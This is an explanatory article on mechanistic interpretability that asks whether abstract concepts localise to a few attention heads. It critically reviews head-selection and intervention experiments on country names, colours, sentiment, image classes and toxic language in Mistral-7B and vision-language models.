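# Whether abstract concepts localise to attention heads as country names and colours do

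## What attention heads write, and what "separable", "abstract" and "localised" mean

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one long vector of numbers for each token, and revises those vectors layer by layer. It then uses the final vector at the last position to score every token that could come next. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) revise the vectors. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, which move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP transforms the vector at a single position, using only the information already there.

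Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's output by the computations inside it, have often tried to tie single attention heads to single concepts. Typically they choose a concept such as colours or country names, rank all the heads by how strongly each seems involved, and alter the few at the top. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) reports that altering eight heads of the language model Mistral-7B, under 1% of the total, made the model noticeably worse at quiz questions whose answer is a country.

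It is an open question whether abstract concepts, such as truthfulness, antonymy (the relation between a word and its opposite) or the form of an argument, behave the same way. This is hard to answer partly because colours and truthfulness differ in more than abstractness. A short list of words can cover the colours but not truthfulness. They may also differ in how easily a flat boundary in the model's activations marks each one off. If truthfulness involved more heads than colours do, any of these differences might be the reason.

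### The vector a head adds

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in.

A head produces its share in three steps. It multiplies the stream at every position by a matrix, which gives a "value" vector for each token. It then takes a weighted average of those value vectors, with weights (the attention pattern) that depend on how well the current token matches each earlier one. Lastly it multiplies the average by an output matrix, which gives a vector as long as the stream itself. Textbooks usually describe the last step differently: they stack the averages r¹, r², … from all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack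 by one large matrix W. Elhage and colleagues point out that W splits into blocks, one for each head, so that

W[r¹; r²; …] = W¹r¹ + W²r² + …

The two sides are the same calculation, but the right-hand side has a separate term for every head. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of heads to which researchers have assigned functions, uses the same sum for each attention layer.

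Most methods in this field depend on that equation. A researcher can run the model on a thousand prompts, record one head's term each time, and study those vectors separately from the rest of the network. The researcher then uses the vectors to compute a selection score, the number a method uses to rank heads for a concept. Basile and colleagues, for instance, measure how much of a head's output they can rebuild from the vectors of words on a list. Because the term is added, the researcher can also delete or rescale it and then run the rest of the model.

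Part of a head's influence on the answer follows directly from the sum. The model computes its scores for the next token, the logits, by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The score for "red" is the dot product of the "red" row with the stream, so it is a sum of dot products, one for each head and MLP that wrote to the stream. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates this slightly. Elhage and colleagues leave it out because neighbouring weights can absorb all of it except a scaling factor that varies with the input.

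The rest of a head's influence is indirect, through the later heads and MLPs that take the altered stream as input. A head may matter a great deal for colours without directly adding to the score of any colour word, because a later head uses its output. Since the later computations are not linear, the effects of several heads need not add up, even though their outputs do.

Heads may not be the right parts to study either. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture, and that single heads, like single neurons, are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. "A colour head" is therefore best understood as a head that matters for colours but may also do other things.

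### Ablation, sign inversion and activation patching

If a head adds the vector h, multiplying its output by a number α changes the stream by (α − 1)h. Zero ablation removes the head's contribution by setting α to 0, which changes the stream by −h. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in the network.

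Sign inversion sets α to −1. This changes the stream by −2h, twice the change under zero ablation, and the head now pushes against whatever it pushed towards before. Basile and colleagues suppress a concept this way; to strengthen one, they set α to 5, a change of +4h. A finding that eight heads are enough to suppress a concept is weaker under sign inversion than it would be under ablation, because inversion makes each head push against the concept, while ablation only removes the head's contribution.

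Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt named. The advantage over ablation is that patching keeps fixed everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the question is about a place, while ablation disturbs all of it together.

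The results also depend on the direction of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda call it denoising when a researcher copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one to see which restore the right answer, and noising when a researcher copies from the corrupted run into the clean one to see which break it. If the answer requires both head A and head B, noising them one at a time finds both, because spoiling either one spoils the answer, but denoising them one at a time finds neither. If either head alone is enough, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Two researchers could therefore report different numbers of important heads for the same mechanism.

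They could also differ because of how they were measured. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt can change the conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda explain part of this by noting that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

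### Linear separability

Take a set of activation vectors x, some from examples of a concept and some from non-examples. The concept is linearly separable in that space if there are a vector w and a number b such that

w·x + b > 0

for every example, and w·x + b ≤ 0 for every non-example. Geometrically, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has all the examples on one side. A linear probe is a classifier that looks for such a w and b in a model's activations. Real data are noisy, so researchers usually settle for a probe that is right most of the time on examples it was not trained on.

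Linear separability is a property of a concept in a particular activation space. "Truthfulness is linearly separable" is therefore incomplete unless we also state the model, the layer, the token position, and whether the vectors come from the whole residual stream or from one head.

Suppose a prompt describes two objects, each either red or blue. Head 1 writes x = 1 if the first object is red and x = −1 if it is blue. Head 2 writes y = 1 or y = −1 for the second object in the same way. The concept "the two objects have the same colour" has examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and non-examples at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These points are the corners of a square, with the two classes on opposite diagonals, and no line separates them. If a line w₁x + w₂y + b = 0 did, with the examples on its positive side, the examples would give w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The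 non-examples would give w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, and adding these gives b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

The two classes also have the same average, (0, 0). One of the most common ways to find a concept direction, a single vector taken to stand for a concept, is to subtract the average of the non-examples from the average of the examples. That fails here because the result is the zero vector, and a method that scores heads by their agreement with this vector would give both heads a score of zero. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a model's activations, proves the general case. When all classes have the same average, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function (the family that includes the usual training losses), and the converse also holds. The first claim holds because a linear predictor's average output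 over a class equals its output at the class average, and convexity means that the spread of points around that average can't reduce the expected loss. If the class averages are the same, the predictor therefore can't do better than giving that one output for every input.

Now suppose that a later MLP multiplies x by y and the model answers "same" when the product is positive. Patching head 1 from a run in which the first object had the other colour flips the answer on all four prompts, and so does patching head 2. Each head controls the answer completely, despite having a selection score of zero. Inverting the sign of either head's output also flips the answer, but inverting both leaves it unchanged because (−x)(−y) = xy. A researcher who only inverted both heads together would therefore conclude that neither matters.

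Once the MLP has written its product z = xy into the stream, the rule z > 0 trivially separates the concept in the space (x, y, z). The concept is the same as before, but it is now measured at a different place.

Moving from the toy case to real models requires some caution, because the theorem in *LEACE* is about expected loss and other measures can behave differently. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal averages do not make every linear score uninformative under AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks examples above non-examples. Plain accuracy can also mislead. For example, the line x + y = 1 puts three of the four corners on the correct side, so a probe can reach 75% accuracy on a concept that is not separable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reported a similar result (XOR means "exactly one of the two",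 which in the toy case is "different colours"). The commenter trained probes on product reviews with the name Alice or Bob in front. The probes were over 90% accurate on the name and on the sentiment separately, but reached at most 75% on the XOR of the two. The commenter marked the result as low-confidence.

The opposite error is to infer from separability that the model uses a concept. Another experiment in that discussion used about 2,400 training statements and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. A hyperplane in that many dimensions can split 2,400 points in general position to match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence that the model represents the concept. Even a good result on new data does not establish that the model uses it. One commenter suggested that XORs of two features might become readable by accident, because a model computes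 one feature slightly differently when the other is present.

### Four things "abstract" can mean

Psychologists ask people to rate words for concreteness, which is roughly how far a word refers to something one can see, hear or touch. "Banana" scores high and "justice" low, and in one sense an abstract concept is one with a low rating. A relation such as antonymy is abstract in another sense, because it holds between two things and no single word is an instance of it. A rule, such as "the third item repeats the first" or "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", is abstract in a third sense, because it stays the same whatever one puts in the slots. Evaluative properties, such as truthfulness or sentiment, are abstract in a fourth sense, because they involve judging a text against a standard.

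None of the four senses of "abstract" determines whether a word list can capture a concept or whether the concept is linearly separable. Nobody can see or touch a month, yet twelve words cover the months, and Basile and colleagues found a head in Mistral-7B whose output lined up with "December", "July" and "October". "The two objects have the same colour" involves only concrete colours, yet no line separates it in the space of the two heads, though a flat boundary separates it perfectly one step later. Each concept has to be checked for each property, and the placements below are provisional.

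| Concept | Linearly separable? | Does a word list capture it? | Abstract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Probably, where the model is about to produce a colour word | Yes | No |
| Country names | Probably, where the model is about to produce a country name | Yes | Hardly, though a country is less tangible than a colour |
| Sentiment | Probably, in much of the residual stream | In part: "awful" is on the list, but "not bad" and irony escape it | Yes, as an evaluative property |
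| Truthfulness | Plausibly within one type of statement; less clear across types | No: a true and a false sentence can use the same words | Yes, as an evaluative property |
| Antonymy | Depends on what one separates from what | No: any word with an opposite can take part | Yes, as a relation |

For antonymy, one could try to separate prompts that ask for an opposite ("hot → cold, wet →") from prompts that ask for something else, such as a capital city. That looks feasible, and it is close to the setting of function vectors, which are sums of head outputs chosen because patching them restores the right answer on such tasks. One could also try to separate pairs of opposites from other pairs, using the concatenated vectors of the two words, but this fails. A linear score on such a pair is one number for the first word plus another for the second, so the scores of (hot, cold) and (wet, dry) have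 the same sum as the scores of (hot, dry) and (wet, cold). The two pairs of opposites therefore cannot both score above zero while the mismatched pairs both score zero or below. The red-and-blue square has the same problem. A linear method can find a relation only after the model has computed it, and will miss it at earlier points in the model.

### Measuring how many heads a concept involves

Localisation is the degree to which a concept's representation or causal effect is concentrated in few heads. A simple measure of causal localisation is the number of heads needed for half the full effect. The full effect is how far the answer moves when all the heads are patched together. The top-ranked head is then patched alone, then the top two together, and so on, until the answer moves half as far. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend weighing the size of a circuit (a set of components that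 together produce a behaviour) against the performance it recovers. They find 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%.

The participation ratio, which physicists use to say how many sites a wave occupies, condenses the effects of single heads into one number. Let e be the effect of patching one head on its own, counted as zero if it is negative. The ratio is

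(Σe)² / Σe²

with both sums running over all the heads. Four heads with an effect of 0.2 each give 0.8² / (4 × 0.04) = 4. A hundred heads with an effect of 0.008 each give 0.8² / (100 × 0.000064) = 100. The total is 0.8 in both cases. Doubling every effect leaves the ratio unchanged, which helps when one compares a concept that moves the output a great deal with one that barely moves it.

Both measures are worth reporting because they can disagree. Suppose one head has an effect of 0.4 and fifty others have effects of 0.008 each, again for a total of 0.8. The participation ratio is 3.9, almost the same as for four equal heads. But if the effects are additive, one head accounts for half of the total, whereas with four equal heads it takes two.

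Both measures depend on accurate estimates of each head's effect. Backup heads can distort these estimates, because they do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Suppose a concept depends on one head with an effect of 0.5 and three with effects of 0.1, for a ratio of 2.3. If backup hides 70% of the largest effect, the researcher measures it as 0.15 and gets a ratio of 3.9, which makes the concept look more widely spread than it is.

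Noise distorts the participation ratio more. Mistral-7B has about a thousand heads. If four of them have an effect of 0.2 and measurement error gives each of the others a spurious 0.001, the ratio rises from 4 to about 20. For this reason alone, an abstract concept whose effects are weaker and harder to measure could look five times as spread out as colours. The effects therefore need to be corrected before any comparison, for example by subtracting the effect that appears when the two runs do not differ in the concept. Heads with a real negative effect, which work against the right answer, need a separate count, because setting their effects to zero leaves them out.

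The precise question is whether abstract concepts spread over more heads than other concepts that are equally separable in the same activation space and equally well captured by a word list. Comparing colours with truthfulness cannot answer it, because the two also differ in word-list coverage and perhaps in separability. A valid comparison also has to use "abstract" in only one of its four senses and keep the intervention and metric the same. Most published experiments were designed for other purposes, and few meet all these conditions.

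## Country names, colours and sentiments: heads found with word lists

Basile and colleagues used a list of country names to find the heads that matter for questions about countries. They applied the same method to colours, sentiments, quantities, digits, traffic signs, satellite scenes, textures and toxic language. The method uses a list of words for each of these, though some are things one can see and toxicity is a judgement about a text.

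### How the method scores a head

The algorithm, Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP), comes from signal processing. It approximates many signals at once with a few building blocks from a fixed collection, called the dictionary. Here the signals are one head's outputs, and the building blocks are rows of the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token.

The researchers run the model on n prompts, record the vector that the head adds at every token, and average these vectors over each prompt. Stacking the averages gives a matrix H with one row per prompt and one column per residual stream dimension (4,096 in Mistral-7B). For the dictionary, they keep only the rows of the unembedding matrix whose tokens are on the word list, such as "France" and "Japan".

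SOMP then builds an approximation of H by adding one dictionary row at a time. Let R be the residual, the part of H that the approximation does not yet cover. At the start R is H itself. Each round has three steps:

1. **Choose a row.** For every dictionary row d, take its dot product with each prompt's residual r, drop the sign, and add up the results: Σ|r·d|. The row with the largest total joins the approximation.
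2. **Refit.** Find the combination of all the rows chosen so far that comes closest to H in the least-squares sense. Every prompt uses the same rows but has its own coefficients.
3. **Update the residual.** Subtract the new approximation from H to get the new R.

The refit is necessary because the rows are not perpendicular. If "France" and "Germany" point partly the same way, some of what the algorithm first put down to "France" may fit "Germany" better, and the coefficients have to change when "Germany" joins. After a fixed number of rounds, typically 50, the head's selection score for the concept is

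1 − (sum of squares of R) / (sum of squares of H)

Basile and colleagues call this the fraction of variance explained. They compute it for every head and alter the top k.

If the list has fewer than 50 tokens, as a list of the ten digits does, the algorithm eventually uses every row that helps, so the order in which it chooses them doesn't affect the score. The score is then the share of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the list. Because the score is a ratio, a head that adds very short vectors can rank first even though it hardly changes the stream. The algorithm also ignores signs when it chooses rows and squares everything when it computes the score, so a head that lowers the score of every country can rank as high as one that raises them.

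### From the logit lens to many words at once

SOMP extends the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the network, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Basile and colleagues point out that this amounts to one round of matching pursuit on one example. SOMP uses many examples together and keeps selecting rows after the first.

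The difference between SOMP and the logit lens is clearest when the dictionary is the whole vocabulary, so that the output describes the head. For the Mistral-7B head that lined up with the months, SOMP's top five tokens were all names of months. The logit lens works on one example at a time, so the researchers took its five best tokens for each question and kept the five that came up most often. For the same head, these were "Sunday", "breakfast", "Oct", "October" and "February".

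For a head in layer 24, the logit lens gave "American" twice, along with "Americans", "America" and "California", while SOMP gave "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". The logit lens ranks similar tokens close together because a vector that points towards "American" also points towards every token with a similar row. SOMP removes what "American" accounts for before selecting the next row, so that row has to account for something else.

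The researchers named such heads by summarising a few tokens. Their label for the head in layer 24, "Nationality", fits well. They labelled another head "Politics", but its tokens, "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", could equally be called news or recent history. Scoring heads against a word list avoids this guesswork because the researcher fixes the concept in advance. A high score doesn't show that a head serves only that concept, since the same head might score just as well on a different list.

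### A separable concept with a score of 1%

To see what raises the score, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the word list has two tokens with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and we run two prompts.

Head A writes (2, 0, 0.5) on one prompt and (0, 2, 0.5) on the other. In the first round both rows have a total of 2, so we can pick either, say (1, 0, 0). The best coefficients are 2 and 0, which leave residuals of (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). In the second round (0, 1, 0) has a total of 2, so we add it, which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.5) on each prompt. The sum of squares of Head A's output is 4 + 0.25 + 4 + 0.25 = 8.5, and the two rows account for 8 of it, so the score is 8/8.5, or 94%.

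Head B writes (0.2, 0, 2) on a prompt in formal English and (0.2, 0, −2) on a prompt in casual English. Its third coordinate separates the two registers perfectly at zero, but the rows on the list cover only the first two coordinates. They account for 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 of the total squared length of 8.08, so the score is 1%. For comparison, fifty perpendicular directions would account for about 1.2% of the squared length of a random vector in Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions.

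Head B could still matter a great deal, since a later layer might use the third coordinate to choose between "purchase" and "buy". The concept is linearly separable in Head B's output, but a method that ranks heads by this word list would put Head B near the bottom. A longer list might help if its rows happened to have a large third coordinate, but that isn't guaranteed.

A head can also score high without separating anything. Suppose Head C writes (2, 0, 0) on every prompt. The first row rebuilds its output exactly, so it scores 100%, even though its output never changes. (This holds if the score is computed from zero, as in the formula above. Basile and colleagues do not say whether they first subtract the head's average output. If they did, Head A would score 100%, Head B would score 0, and Head C would have no variance left to explain.) A high score therefore means that a head writes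 in the directions of the listed words, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for linear separability.

Two of the limits that Basile and colleagues state concern the score. SOMP assumes that a head's output is a linear combination of dictionary rows, so it may miss nonlinear structure, and an incomplete or noisy word list can make SOMP select the wrong heads. Head B illustrates the second problem, because its output has no nonlinear structure and the list doesn't cover the direction that matters.

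### Country names in Mistral-7B

For the country experiment, the researchers used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Country names make up over 6% of the answers in its test split, which is enough to compare country questions with the rest. The researchers ranked Mistral-7B's heads with a list of country names, using only training questions. They then inverted the signs of the top heads while the model answered test questions in one to three words. They varied the number of inverted heads from 2 to 32 and scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one.

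With 8 or more heads inverted, performance fell noticeably on country questions and more gradually on the other questions. Basile and colleagues expected some loss on the other questions because the two groups overlap in subject matter. They show the results in a chart without exact figures, so the size of the gap between the groups is known only roughly.

They made two comparisons to check that the choice of heads mattered. The first used ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and none in common with it. The paper reports that inverting these heads had no significant effect. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, describes the same curves more cautiously as showing a limited impact.

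Random sets are a fairly weak control, though. They match the selected heads in number and layer but not in the length of the vectors they write, and inverting a head that writes a longer vector changes the residual stream more. Most heads may also matter little to the task, which would make a random set easy to beat.

In the other, more demanding comparison, the researchers ranked the heads with the logit lens instead, by the average score each head's output gave to country tokens. Inverting the top heads on this ranking hurt the model's performance on country questions and other questions equally. Both rankings used the same country names, so the list alone does not produce a targeted effect. One likely reason for the equal damage is that an average score favours heads that write long vectors or raise many kinds of tokens at once. SOMP divides by the head's whole output, so a head that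 also writes a lot of other things scores lower.

F1 does not measure what kind of mistake the model makes. The model might name the wrong country, or it might name a city instead. These mistakes would suggest different roles for the inverted heads, and an earlier study of factual recall gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured what each head adds directly to the score of each possible answer, and found that the model reaches the right answer by summing several separate contributions. Some heads attend mainly to the words that state the relation, here "country of", and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the landmark. Others attend to the landmark and raise the scores of facts about it, whether or not they fit the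 relation. Some heads do both, and MLPs also contribute.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda describe an additive pattern, which these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the relation heads add 2 to the score of every country, and the heads attending to "Colosseum" add 1.5 to both "Italy" and "Rome". Italy then gets 3.5, France 2 and Rome 1.5. Neither group of heads gives the answer alone, because the relation heads leave all countries tied and the landmark heads leave Italy tied with Rome.

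SOMP should rank a head highly for a list of country names if the head raises many countries at once, because its output lies mostly along those names' rows. A head that raises "Italy" together with "Rome", "Latin" and "pasta" would score lower, although it does more to pick out the right country. If the top heads in *Head Pursuit* are mostly of the first kind, then the instruction to produce a country name localises to a few heads, but the knowledge of which country is correct could be spread much more widely. Inverting the relation heads in the example lowers every country by 4 and leaves Rome highest, so the model would answer with a city. Counting such answers in the TriviaQA experiment would test this directly.

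### Colours, sentiments and quantities in captions

The clearest numbers come from image captioning. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model built on Mistral-7B, turns each patch of an image into a vector, and the language model processes these vectors along with the text. Basile and colleagues used lists of colour, sentiment and quantity words to score the model's heads on the image patches, then had the model write one-sentence captions for photographs from the Flickr30k dataset.

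They counted how many words from the list appeared in the captions and divided by the count before the intervention. They measured caption quality by CIDEr, which compares a caption with captions written by people, and divided the score by its original value. They ran the experiment once with the sign of the heads' output inverted and once with the output multiplied by five.

| Word list | Heads changed | Words left after inversion | Caption quality | Words at five times the output | Caption quality |
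|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| Colours | 16 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Colours | 32 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiments | 8 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 4.13 | 0.93 |
| Sentiments | 16 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| Sentiments | 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Quantity | 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| Quantity | 32 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

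Inverting random heads from the same layers left all three kinds of words at or slightly above their original level. Inverting 32 heads from the logit lens ranking left 54% of the colour words and lowered caption quality to 0.81. The captions lost as much quality as with SOMP's heads but kept almost four times as many colour words. Inverting the logit lens heads did not reduce sentiment or quantity words.

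The sample captions give an idea of how selective the changes are. With 16 colour heads inverted, a dachshund in a pink sweater became a dachshund in a sweater. With 16 sentiment heads inverted, the caption of a young woman with brown hair and a smile lost the smile but kept the brown hair. Enhancement had the opposite effect, though it didn't always work well. A caption about two women walking dogs became one about three people walking two dogs. The new caption added the number of dogs but also changed the number of people, so presumably at least one of the captions is wrong.

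Eight heads were enough to cut sentiment words to a tenth, while 32 heads still left 14% of the colour words. If we count sentiment as abstract and colour as concrete, the abstract concept needed fewer heads, which should surprise anyone who expects abstract concepts to involve more. Basile and colleagues do not draw this contrast and did not design the experiment to test it, and there are other good reasons not to read the results this way.

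The most important reason is that the experiment measured words. Basile and colleagues give "laugh", "smile", "sad" and "serious" as examples of sentiment words, and in a caption most of these describe a facial expression, which is as visible as a colour. Sentiment as an evaluative property is the attitude a text or scene conveys, which doesn't depend on any particular word. After the intervention, a caption might still describe a cheerful scene without using any word from the list, and the experiment would count that as a success. The experiment establishes only that a few heads control a list of mostly facial and emotional words, which is a word-list concept much like colours.

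Judging from the published ratios, the comparison also rests on very few words. Basile and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger LLaVA-NeXT-13B, and every sentiment ratio they report for it is a multiple of one sixteenth, up to rounding (0.06, 0.25, 0.81, 0.94, 7.31 and so on). This would happen if the original captions contained 16 sentiment words in total. The ratios for LLaVA-NeXT-7B fit a total of 30, in which case inverting 8 heads reduced the count to 3. Treating the 3 as a Poisson count gives a 95% interval from under 1 to almost 9, or up to 0.29 of the original count. This range includes the 0.27 for colours. So few words would also explain why suppressing them barely affected caption quality.

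The order of the concepts doesn't hold across models either. With 8 heads inverted, the share of words left was:

| Model | Colours | Sentiments | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Colour words fell slightly further than sentiment words in LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Gemma3-12B, and much further in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Quantity words fell least in three of the models, but not in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The results suggest that all three kinds of words depend heavily on a small set of heads, with no consistent ranking across models.

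Inverting more heads did not always strengthen the effect. In Gemma3-12B, inverting 8 colour heads left 33% of the colour words, 16 left 41%, and 32 left 106%, by which point caption quality had dropped to 0.68. Basile and colleagues found that 8 heads usually worked better than 16 or 32 in Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they connect with these models having fewer heads. Inverting many heads can disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with colour. This is a problem for measuring localisation by the number of heads needed for a given effect, because that method only works if adding heads brings the effect closer to its full size.

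In Gemma3-12B, many words consist of several tokens, some of them single letters. With the full sentiment list, SOMP therefore chose heads that specialise in producing individual letters and have nothing to do with sentiment. The researchers had to restrict the list to single-token words. Extra heads that reflect spelling could be a more frequent problem for abstract concepts with long or rare words than for colours, most of which have short, common names.

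### Digits, road signs and textures

Basile and colleagues also tested image classification, using the class names as the word list, on six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB), two sets of satellite images (EuroSAT and RESISC45), and textures (DTD). They listed the class names in the prompt and told the model to answer with exactly one. They report accuracy as a share of its value before the intervention.

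In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, disrupting texture classification required inverting more heads than disrupting digit or traffic-sign classification. With 16 heads inverted, accuracy was 0.28 on MNIST and 0.01 on the traffic signs, but 0.94 on the texture dataset DTD. Inverting 32 heads lowered DTD accuracy to 0.58, compared with 0.96 for random heads. Basile and colleagues suggest that more heads may be redundant for this task.

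If this is redundancy, it has little to do with abstractness, because textures can be seen and touched. It also depends on the model. Inverting 16 heads lowered DTD accuracy to 0.76 in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, 0.44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.23 in Gemma3-12B. Inverting random heads left accuracy at 0.94 in Gemma3-12B, but lowered it to 0.81 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Gemma3-12B, accuracy fell from 0.99 with 8 heads inverted to 0.23 with 16 and 0.00 with 32.

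The other datasets varied just as much between models. Eight heads were enough to reduce traffic-sign accuracy to 0.01 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, while 16 heads left it at 0.85 in LLaVA-NeXT-13B. Because two models of the same family can differ this much, a result about one concept in one model is weak evidence of how widely the concept is spread in general.

Some evidence suggests that the selected heads are specific to their subject. Basile and colleagues compared sets of heads using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. When they compared the top 16 heads for each dataset, MNIST and SVHN had a similarity of 0.68 (13 shared heads), and the two satellite datasets had a similarity of 0.39 (9 shared heads). The DTD set shared almost no heads with any other set.

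Inverting the heads for one dataset mostly reduced accuracy on related datasets. For example, inverting the SVHN heads reduced MNIST accuracy to 0.12 and left RESISC45 at 1.00. The classes in both MNIST and SVHN are the ten digits, and the word lists are presumably the same. The overlap between them therefore shows that the ranking is stable when the images change, but not that the method detected a shared meaning in two different lists.

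Traffic signs are a less convincing case. Inverting the digit heads also lowered accuracy on GTSRB, which Basile and colleagues attribute to the numbers on many signs. But inverting the satellite heads had a similar effect. With 32 heads inverted, GTSRB accuracy fell to 0.27 for the EuroSAT heads and 0.17 for the RESISC45 heads, compared with 0.43 for the MNIST heads and 0.16 for the SVHN heads. Satellite images have no numbers to recognise, so a simpler explanation is that many different interventions easily disrupt traffic-sign classification in this model.

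The heads that were inverted may normally help the model recognise what is in the image, or only help it produce the right word. The datasets count an answer as correct only if it matches the class name, so accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. LLaVA-NeXT-13B's result on MNIST suggests that much of the failure is in producing the word. With 32 heads inverted, its accuracy was 0.00. If it had only lost the ability to tell digits apart, it could have guessed and been right about one time in ten. Either the model stopped answering with digits, or the inverted heads pushed it away from the right digit in particular. Both would make sense for heads chosen because they write in the directions of the class names, and neither would mean that the model can no longer recognise the digit.

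### Toxic language and incomplete lists

The toxicity experiment comes closest to testing an evaluative property. Basile and colleagues chose toxicity because no list covers all the ways to be offensive, so the researcher has only some of the relevant words.

The researchers gave Mistral-7B prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, two collections meant to draw out harmful responses. Another language model then extracted the toxic words from Mistral's responses. This model was Llama-3.3-70B according to the conference paper, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B according to Maiorca. The researchers used some of the extracted words to select heads and held out the rest. After inverting the selected heads, they measured how many responses a separately trained classifier labelled toxic and how often the held-out words appeared.

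The table gives both counts as a share of the original. The last two columns show the effect of 32 heads chosen in other ways.

| Prompts and measure | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 32 logit-lens heads | 32 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, classifier | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, held-out words | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.21 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, classifier | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
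| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, held-out words | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 |

The held-out words are the most informative part of the experiment. They were not used to select the heads, yet they fell to 0.72 on one set of prompts and 0.56 on the other when 32 heads were inverted, so the effect extends beyond the words that defined the concept. Basile and colleagues conclude that their method can reach a broad area of meaning from a limited list. This is reasonable, although the held-out words came from the same responses as the listed words. Their rows in the unembedding matrix are probably also close to those of the listed words, so a head that writes in the direction of one swear word will tend to raise similar ones.

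The classifier, which the captioning experiment lacked, judges the whole response, so it can count a response as toxic even if it contains no listed word. On RealToxicityPrompts with 8 heads inverted, the classifier found 17% fewer toxic responses while the held-out words stayed at 1.00. The intervention evidently changed something that the held-out words don't measure. The experiment did not measure how fluent or relevant the responses remained, so some of them may have become less toxic by becoming less coherent. Inverting random heads reduced toxicity by no more than about 5%, which partly eases this concern.

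Inverting random heads increased toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. Maiorca suggests this may be because the random sets exclude the toxic heads by design, so inverting them disrupts heads that would otherwise keep the text harmless. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the random sets are not a neutral baseline.

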